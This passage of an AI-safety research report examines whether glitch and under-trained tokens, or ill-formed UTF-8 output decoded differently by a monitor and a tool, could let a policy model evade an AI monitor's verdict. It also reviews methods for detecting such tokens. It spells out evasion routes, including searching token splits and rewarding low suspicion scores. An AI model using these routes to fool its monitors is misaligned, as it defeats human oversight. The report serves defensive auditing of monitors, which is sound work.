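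Passing token IDs directly to the monitor has mixed effects on safety. The policy model would have to write the under-trained token itself, which is unlikely because that token has a low output score. But the monitor would also receive any unusual splits of the text into tokens, and any unreachable tokens the policy model managed to write.

Splitting a token into smaller ones usually does little harm. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026), Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob split one token at a time at 526 positions in twenty sentences and measured how this changed the probability that a 7-billion-parameter model assigned to a given continuation. The median split made the continuation about 10% less likely, and 39% of splits made it more likely. The worst split made it about 56 times less likely. So a random split would seldom matter to a monitor, but someone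 who could search many splits might find one that does.

### What text cannot carry, and what changes on the way

Some tokens can never reach a monitor as text. These include unreachable tokens, tokens for byte values that valid text doesn't use, and control markers if the software treats their names as ordinary text. The Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral vocabularies also have a token for every byte value, and Land and Bartolo found that the byte tokens for ordinary English letters are redundant because each letter already has its own token. A software update can change which tokens can reach the monitor. Gemma's tokenizer split certain HTML tags that had their own tokens until Google fixed this in response to Land and Bartolo's report.

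For the remaining tokens, tokenization also depends on the characters next to the string. In the toy vocabulary, *ea* remains a separate token in *eat*, but in *seat* it merges into *sea*. Joining messages can have the same effect. If one message ends in *s* and the next begins with *team*, encoding them separately produces s · team, but joining them first produces *steam*. Real tokenizers behave similarly. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* shows that GPT-2's tokenizer encodes two line breaks as one token at the end of a text but as two tokens if a word follows. A string that produces an under-trained token when tested alone may therefore produce different tokens inside a monitor's prompt.

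Formatting can remove the string altogether. Many systems store transcripts as JSON, a common data format, and Python's standard JSON library by default replaces every non-English character with a code, so *é* becomes the six characters `\u00e9`. If the monitor reads the stored version, an under-trained token for a Chinese phrase won't reach it, but one for a long variable name will. Condition 3 can therefore hold for one string and fail for another in the same system.

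### What the policy model would have to know

An anomalous string can enter a transcript by accident. The policy model might copy a variable name, quote a forum username or open a file full of encoded data. Such accidents are unrelated to whether the transcript is harmful, which limits the damage they can do. If one transcript in 10,000 is harmful and one in 10,000 contains a disruptive string by chance, about one in 100 million is both harmful and disruptive to the monitor. A policy model that used the string on purpose could put it in every harmful transcript.

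To use such a token against its monitor, a model would need to identify which model is monitoring it, which strings that monitor misreads, and which of those strings would also change the verdict. Nobody seems to have tested whether current models can do this. Land and Bartolo published detailed results for each open model they analysed, so some candidate strings are public and may be in the training text of newer models. But knowing the monitor's tokenizer isn't enough, since GPT-2, GPT-J and Phi-2 share a tokenizer and have different under-trained tokens. Publishing a string may also make it less useful, because discussions of it can end up in later training text, from which models can learn the token.

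A policy model that acts as its own monitor wouldn't automatically be able to identify its own weak tokens either. Nothing in its input marks a token as under-trained, and the usual scans require access to the embedding table. An agent with a copy of the monitor's weights could run a scan itself, so a capable policy model could find weak tokens more easily for an open-weight monitor than for a closed one.

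Training could also produce such strings without the policy model knowing about their effect. If developers reward the policy model for low suspicion scores, training will reinforce any string that happens to lower them. But the model first has to write the string by chance, which is slow if the probability is one in a million. It is more likely to write strings that it can spell with familiar tokens. Wolf and colleagues also found that models trained to predict text split into tokens in varied ways write non-canonical tokens themselves.

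### Output that is not valid text

The policy model's output has been valid text so far, but it doesn't have to be. UTF-8, the standard text encoding, represents each character with one to four bytes, and only certain byte sequences are well-formed. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) proves that almost any modern vocabulary lets a model write ill-formed output.

Let V be the vocabulary, with each token written as a string of bytes. Let V\* be every string that joining tokens from V can produce, and let U\* be every well-formed UTF-8 string. The theorem is:

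If V contains a token that is not in U\*, then V\* contains a string that is not in U\*.

The proof starts from an ill-formed token in V. A model can write that token and nothing else, so the token by itself is a string in V\*. It is not in U\*, so V\* contains an ill-formed string.

The theorem applies to many tokenizers. Some, including those of Qwen, Llama 3 and OpenAI's models since GPT-2, build tokens from any bytes that often occur together, even if the token ends in the middle of a character. Others, such as those of Gemma and Mistral, use whole characters wherever they can and single-byte tokens for rare ones. Both kinds contain ill-formed tokens, so the theorem covers both. It doesn't show how often models write ill-formed output, and Firestone and colleagues don't estimate this.

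Their other main result is that decoding bytes in pieces can give different text from decoding them together. Suppose the toy vocabulary gains two tokens, one for each of the two bytes that encode *é*. A program that joins the bytes before decoding them gets *é*. A program that decodes each token as it arrives gets two ill-formed fragments, and most programs replace each with the mark �, producing �� instead of *é*. In symbols, if D is the decoding function and x and y are strings of bytes, D(xy) is not always equal to D(x)D(y). If a character's bytes are split between x and y, neither part can be decoded correctly alone. Joining the two results afterwards doesn't help, because the original bytes have been lost.

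Decoding output in pieces has caused bugs in real software. In 2023, a user of Hugging Face's Text Generation Inference, a program that runs models and sends out text as they write it, reported missing and garbled characters. vLLM, OpenLLM and SGLang, which are similar programs, had similar problems for the same reason. All four adopted much the same fix. They keep the tokens and hold back new text while it ends in a replacement mark, since the next token may complete the character. This works for characters split across tokens, but it can't repair output that is ill-formed as a whole.

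Firestone and colleagues found a more serious failure in SynCode, a tool that forces a model's output to follow a fixed grammar. They asked a model to reply to each of 100 tweets with one of three emoji. The old version of SynCode, which checked characters instead of bytes, crashed on all 100. A version that checked bytes never crashed. Some monitors use tools like this to keep their scores in the right format. A monitor that can write only digits wouldn't trigger this bug, but one that also has to quote suspicious text might return no verdict.

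### When the monitor reads different text

Programs that encounter ill-formed bytes either reject the output, drop the bad bytes or replace them. Suppose the policy model writes *s*, then a stray byte, then *team*. A program that drops the byte produces *steam*, one that replaces it produces *s�team*, and one that rejects the output produces nothing. If the monitor's software replaces bad bytes but the program that runs the policy model's commands drops them, the monitor reads a harmless-looking fragment while the other program runs a complete word. For this reason, the Unicode standard strongly discourages silently dropping ill-formed bytes, and warns that doing so is especially dangerous in text that contains program code.

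This failure requires two separate decoding steps that treat the bytes differently, for example if the monitor reads a live stream while a tool receives the finished output. If one program decodes the output once and sends the same string to both, they receive the same text, even if some of it is garbled. The failure can happen without an anomalous token in the monitor's vocabulary, so a scan of that vocabulary wouldn't reveal it. The monitor may correctly judge the text it receives, but that text differs from what the tool receives.

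## What an anomalous token does to the model that reads it

Condition 4 is that the token disrupts the monitor's verdict, not just its reading of one string. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, because researchers have usually measured what anomalous tokens do to models that copy text or answer questions, and have seldom tested models that return a score.

### How far the damage reaches

The observed effects range from misreading one string to giving an answer unrelated to the request. In the examples below, a hypothetical model never learned the toy token *ea* and receives the word *eat*.

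| Reach | Example | What a monitor with the same fault would return |
|---|---|---|
| One string | The model copies *eat* as *east* but gets the rest of the sentence right | A verdict, perhaps with a misquoted file name |
| The rest of the answer | The model writes "Here is the word:" and stops, or repeats one word until it reaches its output limit | No verdict |
| The whole request | The model ignores the question and writes about trains | No verdict, or a verdict unrelated to the transcript |

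Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, classified the failures of seven models from 2022 and 2023. They asked the models to repeat tokens, spell them and count their characters, and found 7,895 glitch tokens across three tokenizers. For two of the models, the failures on the repetition task break down as follows.

| What the model wrote instead of the token | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
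|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 72.4% | 29.7% |
| The question again, or a request for the missing string | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| A near miss in spelling | 1.9% | 27.3% |
| Something unrelated | 0.8% | 15.5% |
| A refusal | 1.0% | 0% |

Many of these failures are minor. The random characters came from tokens that contain only punctuation and symbols, and returning a slightly different row of brackets is a small error. One of GPT-4's refusals involved an offensive word, so it probably had more to do with the model's content rules than its tokenizer. The answers that restate the question matter more for a monitor, because some of them stop just where the string should appear.

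Glitch tokens can also make answers longer. With no limit on length, Li and colleagues found that answers about glitch tokens averaged 199 tokens, compared with 59 for normal tokens. A few very long loops could account for the higher average. If 95% of the answers had the normal length, the other 5% would average more than 2,800 tokens, and a monitor with an output limit of 1,000 tokens might return no verdict in those cases. Newer work doesn't show how common such loops are today. In *GlitchPatch*, for example, Tang and colleagues cut off every answer in their vocabulary tests at 64 tokens.

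An anomalous token can make a model's whole answer about the wrong subject. Li and colleagues asked an older OpenAI model about a game studio, and it answered sensibly when the tokenizer split the studio's name in two. After they removed a space, the name became a single token and the model wrote about curry dishes. Tang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model mistook an icon library for a game about building forts. Both questions were about the misread name, so misreading that one string was enough to spoil the answer.

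It would be more serious if a token changed how the model treats unrelated parts of a request. There are hints of this. The same older OpenAI model responded to one string of punctuation with an insult. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) links glitch tokens to unsafe outputs across many models and to failures in moderation systems. The moderation finding comes closest to condition 4 because those systems return verdicts.

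### What changes inside the model

A misread token can affect a verdict only by changing the model's calculations at later positions in the text. Attention is the part of the model that carries information between positions. At position i, the model gives each token j up to that point a weight a_ij, and then mixes the information from all of them:

a_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d)

output_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

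Here q_i and k_j are lists of d numbers that the model calculates for the two positions, and v_j is the information that token j passes on. The weights add up to 1. If the position where a monitor writes its score gives an anomalous token a weight of 0.001, that token supplies a thousandth of the mix, but a weight of 0.9 leaves only a tenth for the rest of the transcript. A model repeats this calculation many times in each layer. Each layer also contains an MLP, a network that processes every position separately.

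Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchProber*, compared attention weights and MLP values for glitch and normal tokens. They asked Llama 2 7B to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens, and it failed on 6,425. They then recorded these values on the model's first pass through the 6,425 failed prompts and through the same number of prompts with normal tokens. The attention weights for normal tokens were mostly low and smoothly distributed, while those for glitch tokens were much more irregular. The MLP values for normal tokens formed a dense cluster, and those for glitch tokens were widely scattered.

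To see where in the model the two groups diverge, Zhang and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the values of one group to turn them into those of the other. For two groups of n single numbers, each sorted from lowest to highest, the simplest version is

W = (1/n) Σ_k |x_k − y_k|

If three normal tokens had attention weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and three glitch tokens had weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the distance would be (0 + 0.4 + 0.7) / 3, or about 0.37. In Llama 2, the distance was greatest in layers 19 to 31, the last 13 of 32, which suggests that the disturbance grows as it passes through the model. Qwen 7B and Mistral 7B showed similar irregularities. In Qwen, the attention weights for normal tokens were mostly below 0.2, while those for glitch tokens were concentrated between 0.8 and 1.

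These differences probably contribute to the failures, because moving the MLP values back towards normal repaired about half of the glitch tokens. But a difference in the late layers is hard to interpret. Those layers prepare the next word, and Zhang and colleagues had selected tokens for which the model would get the next word wrong, so part of the difference may come from a failure to write the token rather than a failure to read it. The prompts were also short questions about the token itself, and a model may give the same token far less weight in a transcript of 10,000 tokens.

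### Damage in ordinary tasks

The largest recent measurement is in *GlitchPatch*. Tang and colleagues drew 2,000 glitch tokens at random for each of five models and used each one in three tasks.

| Task | What the model had to do | Success rate, mean of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Question about an entity | Give a relevant answer about something whose name contains the token | 43.7% |
| Exact copying | Repeat a sentence of 15–25 tokens that contains it | 39.5% |
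| Code completion | Finish a function that uses it as a name | 52.6% |

The mean accuracy was 45.2%, and 70.7% of the tokens caused a failure in at least one task. This share ranged from 67.4% for Llama 3.1 70B to 74.6% for Gemma 4 E4B, the smallest model in the group, so using a larger model helped only slightly.

The failures cluster on the same glitch tokens. If failures on the three tasks were independent, only about 9% of tokens would pass all three (0.437 × 0.395 × 0.526), but 29.3% did. Tokens that failed at least one task failed an average of 2.3.

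The token may not cause every failure. Tang and colleagues don't report how the models perform on the same tasks with ordinary words, and a small model may have no information about an obscure software library, however the tokenizer splits the library's name. Their repair method helps separate the two causes because it gives the model the same text as a different sequence of tokens. It raised mean accuracy to 67.8%, so the token accounts for a loss of roughly 23 percentage points. The remaining failures could come from tokens the method didn't repair or from hard questions.

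The sample also contains few severely under-trained tokens. In the Llama 3 models compared earlier, the strict count of under-trained tokens was about a fortieth of the broad count of glitch tokens. If the same ratio held here, fewer than 50 of 2,000 glitch tokens would be severely under-trained. The averages mostly describe milder cases, and a severe token could do considerably more damage.

All three tasks depend on the string itself, so they don't measure whether a monitor could still judge the rest of a transcript.

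### Whether the damage spreads to nearby text

Tang and colleagues ran another relevant test, although they designed it to check whether their repair did harm. They took 500 glitch tokens for each of three models. For each token, a language model wrote a sentence of 40–60 tokens containing the string and a question answerable from the neighbouring words alone. The models answered 89.4% of these questions correctly with the glitch tokens in place and 89.3% after the repair.

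The 89.4% figure alone can't show whether the tokens did any damage, because the models weren't also tested on the same sentences with an ordinary word in place of the string. Comparing answers before and after the repair is more useful. The models made 159 errors in 1,500 answers while the glitch tokens were present. If the tokens had caused many of these errors, the repair should have corrected many, but it corrected only 6 and introduced 7 new ones. With so few changed answers, removing the tokens probably changes accuracy by no more than about half a percentage point on average, in either direction.

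A second test shows a small effect on the text that follows. Tang and colleagues placed 1,000 glitch tokens for each of ten models in passages of about 200 tokens, and measured how well the model predicted the next 32 tokens. The measure was the loss

L = −Σ_k ln p_k

where p_k is the probability that the model gave to the k-th of those tokens. These 32 tokens were identical before and after the repair, so the comparison is fair. The repair reduced the loss by 3.8% on average. If a model gave each following token a probability of 10%, for example, a reduction of this size would raise it to about 10.9%.

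So a glitch token makes the following text harder to predict, but usually not by much. Some of this effect may occur simply because the model doesn't know what the string means. A passage that names a software library will probably go on to discuss software, and a model that can't read the name has to predict those words without that clue. This would also explain why the questions about neighbouring words showed no measurable damage, because the model would lose one piece of information and still read the other words normally.

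Standard benchmarks give a rough idea of what happens when such tokens turn up by chance. Across the ten models, 489 test items contained a glitch token that the method could replace. Replacing these tokens turned 5 wrong answers into right ones and 2 right answers into wrong ones. The other 482 results didn't change, including those for all 101 programming problems. Answering a benchmark question is somewhat like giving a verdict, since the model reads a whole text and returns one result. On this evidence, a random glitch token changes the result in about 1% of cases. That is below the invented 5% for condition 4 in the worked example, but it may not apply to a policy model that chooses its strings deliberately.

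The tests are too small to rule out that a small fraction of glitch tokens have severe effects. If one glitch token in 1,000 completely disrupted a model, a sample of 1,500 would probably contain one or two, and they would barely affect the average. No one tested several glitch tokens in the same text either.

### From a wrong answer to a wrong verdict

To see when a misreading changes the verdict, let T_a be a transcript with an anomalous string, T_h the same transcript with a harmless string in its place, and τ the threshold for an alarm. In the notation from the background section, the token causes a missed alarm only if

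M(x, T_a) ≤ τ < M(x, T_h)

To get a transcript past the monitor, the token has to lower the score by at least the amount by which it would otherwise exceed the threshold. Imagine a crude monitor that starts at 10 points, then adds 40 for a command that deletes backups, 20 for a disabled log and 10 for a misleading comment. The total is 80 and the threshold is 50, so the token has to remove at least 30 points. If it keeps the monitor from reading the name of the log, the score drops to 60 and the monitor still flags the transcript. If it keeps the monitor from reading the deletion command, the score drops to 40 and the transcript passes.

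Real monitors don't add up points like this, but the effect on them also depends on whether the misread string holds the decisive evidence. A long transcript of obvious sabotage repeats the evidence many times, while a well-hidden attack may leave only one revealing line and already score close to the threshold. Condition 4 is therefore most likely to hold for the attacks that monitors already find hardest to detect.

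Repetition tests also exaggerate the problem for a monitor that answers only with a number, because it never has to write the token. If the software restricts its output to digits, the monitor can't get stuck copying the string or fill its answer with random characters.

Many monitors, however, write an explanation before the score, which makes them more like the models in the tests above. A monitor that tries to quote an anomalous string might return no score, either because it loops until it reaches its output limit or because it stops early. But if it misquotes a name in its explanation, a reviewer might notice the misreading, which would be impossible from the score alone.

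### How judges handle garbled or unfamiliar text

Some studies have tested verdicts directly, using text that is hard to read for other reasons. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 3,822 short texts, each about two named people, and asked whether each text supported a stereotyped claim about one person, the other, or neither. They then garbled the texts and counted how often each model's verdict changed. The figures below are for a fairly mild level of garbling, which changed between 16% and 47% of the tokens.

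| Judge | Lost punctuation and capitals | Typing errors | Both, plus informal spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.5% | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.3% | 10.7% | 12.3% |

The best judges were very steady even though much of the text had changed. Results varied much more between judges than between kinds of noise, so a result for one monitor may be a poor guide to another.

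Garbled text almost never prevented a verdict. Ryu and colleagues recorded 35 unreadable answers in the whole experiment, all from Gemma. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026), a study of safety classifiers for Bangla, found four in 36,882. But the judges in both studies gave short answers in a fixed format, and Ryu and colleagues switched off the longer reasoning of the two models that offer it. A monitor that writes at length has more opportunities to fail in this way.

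Wrong verdicts help a policy model when they pass bad output as acceptable, and the two studies disagree on whether errors mostly go that way. With typing errors, Llama 3.1 8B changed 240 neutral verdicts to biased and only 2 biased verdicts to neutral. For GPT-5.4, the numbers were 30 and 24. If monitors behaved like the weaker judges, garbled text would mostly cause false alarms. Kabir and colleagues found the opposite when they presented 1,351 unsafe requests in Bangla script and again in Latin letters, as many Bangla speakers write online. Six language models labelled 47.0% of the requests safe in Bangla script and 63.4% in Latin letters.

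The tasks may explain the difference. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge must take in the whole text to reach a neutral verdict but can pick a side from a single surviving fragment. In the Bangla study, a model that didn't understand a request found nothing harmful in it and so labeled it "safe". Most monitors have the same default, because they look for signs of wrongdoing and return a low score if they find none. The Bangla result therefore probably better predicts how a monitor would err on text it can't read.

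The Bangla study also suggests that the difficulty came from the models' training, not the text. Kabir and colleagues trained a small classifier on all the written forms, and it missed at most 1% of the unsafe requests in each. The effect of Latin letters varied widely among the six general models. The miss rate rose from 49.2% to 87.8% for Cohere's Command A+, but only from 47.4% to 49.1% for Gemma 4 31B.

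A more capable model can be less robust to errors in a text than a smaller one. *PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025) tested safety classifiers on 900 Polish texts, before and after adding between 1 and 20 random errors to each. Performance was measured by F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4.1 fell from 0.81 to 0.56, while the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano stayed at about 0.70. A small classifier trained on Polish safety data fell only from 0.93 to 0.91.

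Changes to spacing can alter a judge's verdict even when every word stays the same. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four judges gave the same result after blank lines, extra spaces or indentation were added to a text. On two of the three benchmarks that included such changes, the judges did worse on these tests than on any other kind, including paraphrases. Judges that answered yes or no were more consistent than judges that gave a score from 1 to 6. Each test used only ten texts, so one changed verdict moves a result by ten percentage points, and the findings are suggestive at best. A change in score also matters less for a monitor than for a benchmark, unless the score crosses the alarm threshold.

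A model can often tell that text is unreadable if someone asks it to check. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how easily a person could follow another model's written reasoning. Clean reasoning scored close to 100%. When the researchers encoded the reasoning, replaced its words with nonsense or kept switching languages, it scored between 0% and 50%. But these changes affected most of the text. On the same scale, reasoning with only an occasional unintelligible phrase still gets 75%, so one strange string in a long transcript would hardly stand out. A model that misreads a token as an ordinary word might not notice anything wrong.

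None of these tests of garbled or unfamiliar text isolates the effect of under-trained tokens. Typing errors usually break a word into smaller pieces that the model knows. In the toy vocabulary, the misspelling *staem* becomes five single letters, whereas the correctly spelled word *eat* contains the untrained token *ea*. The studies' error rates could be too high as estimates for condition 4, because the studies changed large parts of each text and a policy model might insert only one or two strings. They could instead be too low, because a misspelled word still carries some of its meaning and an untrained token may carry none.

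## How anomalous tokens are found

To test a monitor on under-trained tokens, its operator first needs to identify them. Published lists are only a partial guide, because models that share a tokenizer can fail on different tokens. Li and colleagues reported a 65% overlap between the glitch tokens of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 34% between those of two sizes of Llama 2. The operator therefore has to audit the exact model it uses and repeat the audit whenever that model changes.

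### Checking the tokenizer

The check that needs the least compute uses only the tokenizer. The operator decodes each vocabulary entry to text, encodes that text again, and compares the token numbers. Suppose someone adds *seat* to the toy vocabulary as token 10, without a merge rule. Its text encodes to sea · t, or tokens 9 and 4, so token 10 is unreachable. The under-trained token *ea* passes the check because its text encodes to token 5 again.

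Fan, Li and Li (2026) ran this check on Llama 2 7B in *GlitchCleaner*. Of the model's 32,000 vocabulary entries, they excluded 224 that were unreachable, 2 that don't decode to valid text, and 3 control markers. Excluding these entries mostly just shortens the rest of the audit, since plain text can't carry an unreachable token to a monitor. If the monitor receives token numbers directly, the unreachable entries have to stay in the audit.

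The check can't handle partial-character tokens, which don't decode and so have no text to encode. Land and Bartolo leave them out of their later steps because it is hard to build test prompts for them automatically. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, leave them out on the grounds that they don't correspond to meaningful text from users. But if the tokenizer splits a character into several tokens, ordinary text containing that character will bring those tokens to the monitor. An operator whose monitor reads many scripts would have to test them as parts of whole characters.

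### Signs of neglect in the embeddings

Land and Bartolo rank the remaining tokens by how untrained their embeddings look. Where a model has separate tables for reading and writing tokens, the simplest indicator is the length of a token's row in the reading table. Training adjusts that row only when the token appears in the text. Most developers also use weight decay, a setting that shrinks the model's weights slightly at every step. If a token never appears, and the settings stay constant, the length of its row after n steps is

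‖E_n‖ = (1 − ηλ)^n ‖E_0‖

where ‖E‖, the norm, is the square root of the sum of the row's squared numbers, η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, for example, 100,000 steps would shrink the row to about 5% of its original length. The rows of common tokens don't vanish in this way, because training keeps pushing them back. The operator can sort the table by norm and treat the shortest rows as suspects.

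How developers applied weight decay affects how well the norm of a token's input embedding indicates that the token is untrained. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, weight decay affected only the embedding rows used in a training step, so the rows of unused tokens stayed at their starting values. Land and Bartolo found that those values were low enough for the norm to remain a good indicator. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay, so they had to use the output embedding table instead. OLMo v1.7 does have weight decay, and the norms of its untrained tokens are close to zero.

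Other models, including GPT-2, Gemma and Command R, have tied embeddings, so they use one table for both reading and writing tokens. Every training step then changes every row, so a short row no longer reliably indicates an untrained token. But the rows of untrained tokens end up pointing in a similar direction, so the operator can look for these tokens by measuring how close each row is to that direction.

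The calculation starts with a set R of tokens that are almost certainly untrained. It averages their rows in the writing table, and then finds each token's cosine distance from the average:

u = (1/|R|) Σ_{r in R} E_r

C_i = 1 − (E_i · u) / (‖E_i‖ ‖u‖)

A distance of 0 means the two vectors point the same way, 1 means they are at right angles, and 2 means they point in opposite directions. Suppose the toy vocabulary has two deliberately unused tokens, with rows (−3, 1) and (−5, −1). Their average is u = (−4, 0), with norm 4. If the row for *ea* is (−4, 3), its norm is 5 and its dot product with u is 16, so the distance is 1 − 16/20 = 0.2. Invented rows for two other tokens give larger distances.

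| Token | Uses in the encoded sample | Row | Cosine distance from u |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ea* | 0 | (−4, 3) | 0.2 |
| *eam* | 1 | (0, 2) | 1.0 |
| *team* | 5 | (3, 4) | 1.6 |

There is no natural cut-off between trained and untrained, so only the ranking matters.

The operator has to choose R by hand. Good candidates are reserved tokens, tokens for byte values that valid text never uses, and spare rows beyond the end of the vocabulary. Reserved tokens are slightly risky because, as noted earlier, some have been trained.

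Land and Bartolo also tried more complicated versions, such as subtracting the average of all rows first, and found no consistent benefit. On OLMo v1.7, each of five indicators led to between 175 and 179 confirmed tokens. The spread was wider on Gemma 2B, from 2,889 to 3,310 for the four indicators that apply to tied embeddings.

For a monitor with separate tables for reading and writing tokens, the norm in the reading table is probably a better measure than the cosine distance, because a monitor mainly reads. Tokens that appeared in training only as input, such as Jamba's start-of-text marker, have undertrained rows in the writing table. The cosine distance would flag these tokens even though the monitor can read them well.

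### Confirming the suspects

A suspicious embedding doesn't prove that a token causes trouble, so Land and Bartolo apply their repetition test to the top 2% of the ranking. The test uses three prompts. One contains a long run of identical examples in which a device repeats its input, another has an assistant explain what the string means, and the last just repeats the string many times. The model generates three tokens after each prompt. The test flags the candidate token only if the model's probability for it stays under 1% at every step, so a token that reached 3% even once would not be flagged.

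The best evidence for the method comes from OLMo v1.7, because the Allen Institute for AI could supply counts of how often each token appeared in training. The indicators closely tracked those counts, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. Prompting the model with all 49,575 suitable tokens confirmed 191 as anomalous. Of these, 175 were among the 993 top candidates, so testing only that shortlist would have found 92% of them with about 2% of the prompting. About 18% of the shortlisted tokens were confirmed, compared with about one in 3,000 of the rest.

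When most of the shortlist fails, as happened with Qwen1.5, the operator should keep working down the ranking until failures become rare.

The prompt tests and the embeddings sometimes give conflicting results, and Land and Bartolo don't think the prompt tests are always right. Some models fail a test because they translate a foreign string into English, and tokens that appeared only as input fail for the reason given above. Other tokens pass but still cause errors, partly because the 1% threshold is strict and the prompts are extremely repetitive. A careful operator would keep a token on the list if its embedding looks badly under-trained, even if it passes.

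### Searching by clusters, activations and uncertainty

Another detector, Li and colleagues' GlitchHunter, relies on their observation that glitch tokens tend to lie close together in the embedding table. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours, divides the network into clusters, and tests whether the model can repeat, spell and give the length of a random 5% of the tokens in each cluster. It discards clusters whose samples contain no glitch tokens, then repeats the process on the remaining tokens until no more are discarded.

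The operator needs the embedding table and a way to prompt the model. Across eight models, Li and colleagues report an average precision of 99.4%, meaning nearly all flagged tokens were glitch tokens, and an average recall of 63.2%, meaning the method found just under two thirds of the glitch tokens. Their listed running times average about 83 minutes per model, compared with 365 minutes for testing the whole vocabulary.

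The recall figure should be treated with some caution. One of their comparison methods picks a random half of the vocabulary, which should contain about half of the glitch tokens, but they report a recall of 39% for it. Precision was below 100% only for ChatGLM2, at 95.5%. They attribute this to its smaller vocabulary making the embedding space denser, though fewer tokens in the same number of dimensions would normally make it sparser.

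GlitchHunter is most likely to miss a glitch token surrounded by normal ones. If a cluster of 40 tokens contains a single glitch token and the method samples two, it has a 95% chance of discarding the whole cluster.

GlitchProber uses the model's internal activity instead. Zhang and colleagues ask the model to repeat a random 10% of its vocabulary and label each token by whether the model succeeds. They record each token's attention weights and MLP values in selected late layers and compress them to 75 numbers. A simple classifier learns to separate the two groups from these numbers, then sorts the remaining 90% of the vocabulary. This is faster than having the model write an answer for each token, because the classifier needs only one pass through the model per token.

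The classifier alone is not very accurate, so GlitchProber retests every token the classifier flags and drops those the model can repeat. Its precision is 100% because the retest applies the definition of a glitch token. Average recall across five models was 64.5%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.78 in the main comparison, although the paper's abstract gives 0.86. In a separate experiment, leaving out the retest lowered F1 from 0.86 to 0.52. Labelling a sample of 70% of Llama 2's vocabulary instead of 10% raised recall only from 69% to 78%.

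The classifier labels more than a third of glitch tokens as normal, and the retest can't recover them. GlitchProber also needs full access to the model's internal values, so the operator of a closed model can't use it.

Wu and colleagues start from the idea that a model becomes uncertain when it has to repeat a token it doesn't know. Their method, GlitchMiner, measures this uncertainty as entropy:

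H(t) = −Σ_v p(v) ln p(v)

where t is the token that the model has to repeat and p(v) is the probability it gives to each vocabulary entry v as the next token. If the toy model has to repeat *ea* and gives it a probability of 97%, with 1% for each of three other tokens, the entropy is 0.17. If it gives four tokens 25% each, the entropy is 1.39.

Calculating this for every token would be slow, so GlitchMiner searches step by step. From a starting token c, it takes the 32 nearest tokens in the embedding table and estimates the entropy of each from the slope at c:

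Ĥ(t) = H(c) + ∇H(c) · (e_t − e_c)

Here e_t and e_c are the embeddings of the two tokens, and the gradient ∇H(c) gives how entropy changes as the embedding moves away from c. The estimate is good only over short distances, so the search stays among close neighbours. GlitchMiner then tests the eight tokens with the highest estimates and uses the one with the highest actual entropy as the next starting point. A token counts as a glitch only if the model fails to repeat it with all three of the prompts that Wu and colleagues use.

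They measured how many glitch tokens each method found among its first 1,000 and 2,000 candidates.

| Model | GlitchHunter | Land and Bartolo's method | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25, then 56 | 664, then 935 | 568, then 1,164 |
| Llama 2 7B | 61, then 126 | 100, then 186 | 319, then 532 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75, then 180 | 1,000, then 1,893 | 1,000, then 1,839 |
| Mean of ten models | 41, then 83 | 554, then 886 | 612, then 980 |

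GlitchMiner's average lead over Land and Bartolo's method at 2,000 candidates is 10.7%, or about 7% without Llama 2. Land and Bartolo's simpler method did better in the first 1,000 candidates on Llama 3.1 and in the first 2,000 on Qwen2.5. The two Gemma models may not have been a fair test of it, because they have tied embeddings. Wu and colleagues describe the method as a search for small norms, which is not what Land and Bartolo recommend for such models. GlitchHunter's low numbers may be partly due to the measure, which suits a ranked list better than a method that narrows down clusters over several rounds.

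These yields don't show how many glitch tokens a method missed, because nobody tested the rest of the vocabulary by the same standard. On Qwen2.5, the two better methods were still finding hundreds of glitch tokens in their second thousand candidates, so they probably missed many more.

A search based on entropy also misses confident misreadings. If the toy model had to repeat *ea* but gave *eam* a probability of 97%, the entropy would again be 0.17, the same as if it had copied the string correctly. This matters for monitors because neither the monitor nor its operator would easily notice such an error.

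### Testing the whole vocabulary

GlitchQuiz, which Tang and colleagues introduced in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, is closer to an exam than a search. In Tang and colleagues' later work on repair, the model had to complete the three tasks described earlier for every entry in its vocabulary, with strict rules for marking the answers:

| Task | Passes if |
|---|---|
| Repeat the string | Every byte matches |
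| Spell it character by character | Every character is there, in the right order |
| Count its characters | The number is correct |

Testing all 248,320 entries in Qwen3.8's vocabulary takes about 745,000 prompts. The operator needs the tokenizer and the model's answers, but not the model's embeddings or internal values. The tests also cover partial-character tokens. If part of such a token decodes to text, the tasks use that part. Otherwise, the model has to spell and count individual bytes.

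When GlitchQuiz covers the whole vocabulary, its precision and recall are both 100% by definition, because a glitch token is defined as one that fails the quiz. Tang and colleagues' claim that it surpasses earlier detectors therefore depends on whether the quiz has the right tasks. Counting characters is the most doubtful task, since models often miscount the letters in words they understand. Tang and colleagues defend it by noting that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes, so the failures aren't just a general weakness at counting.

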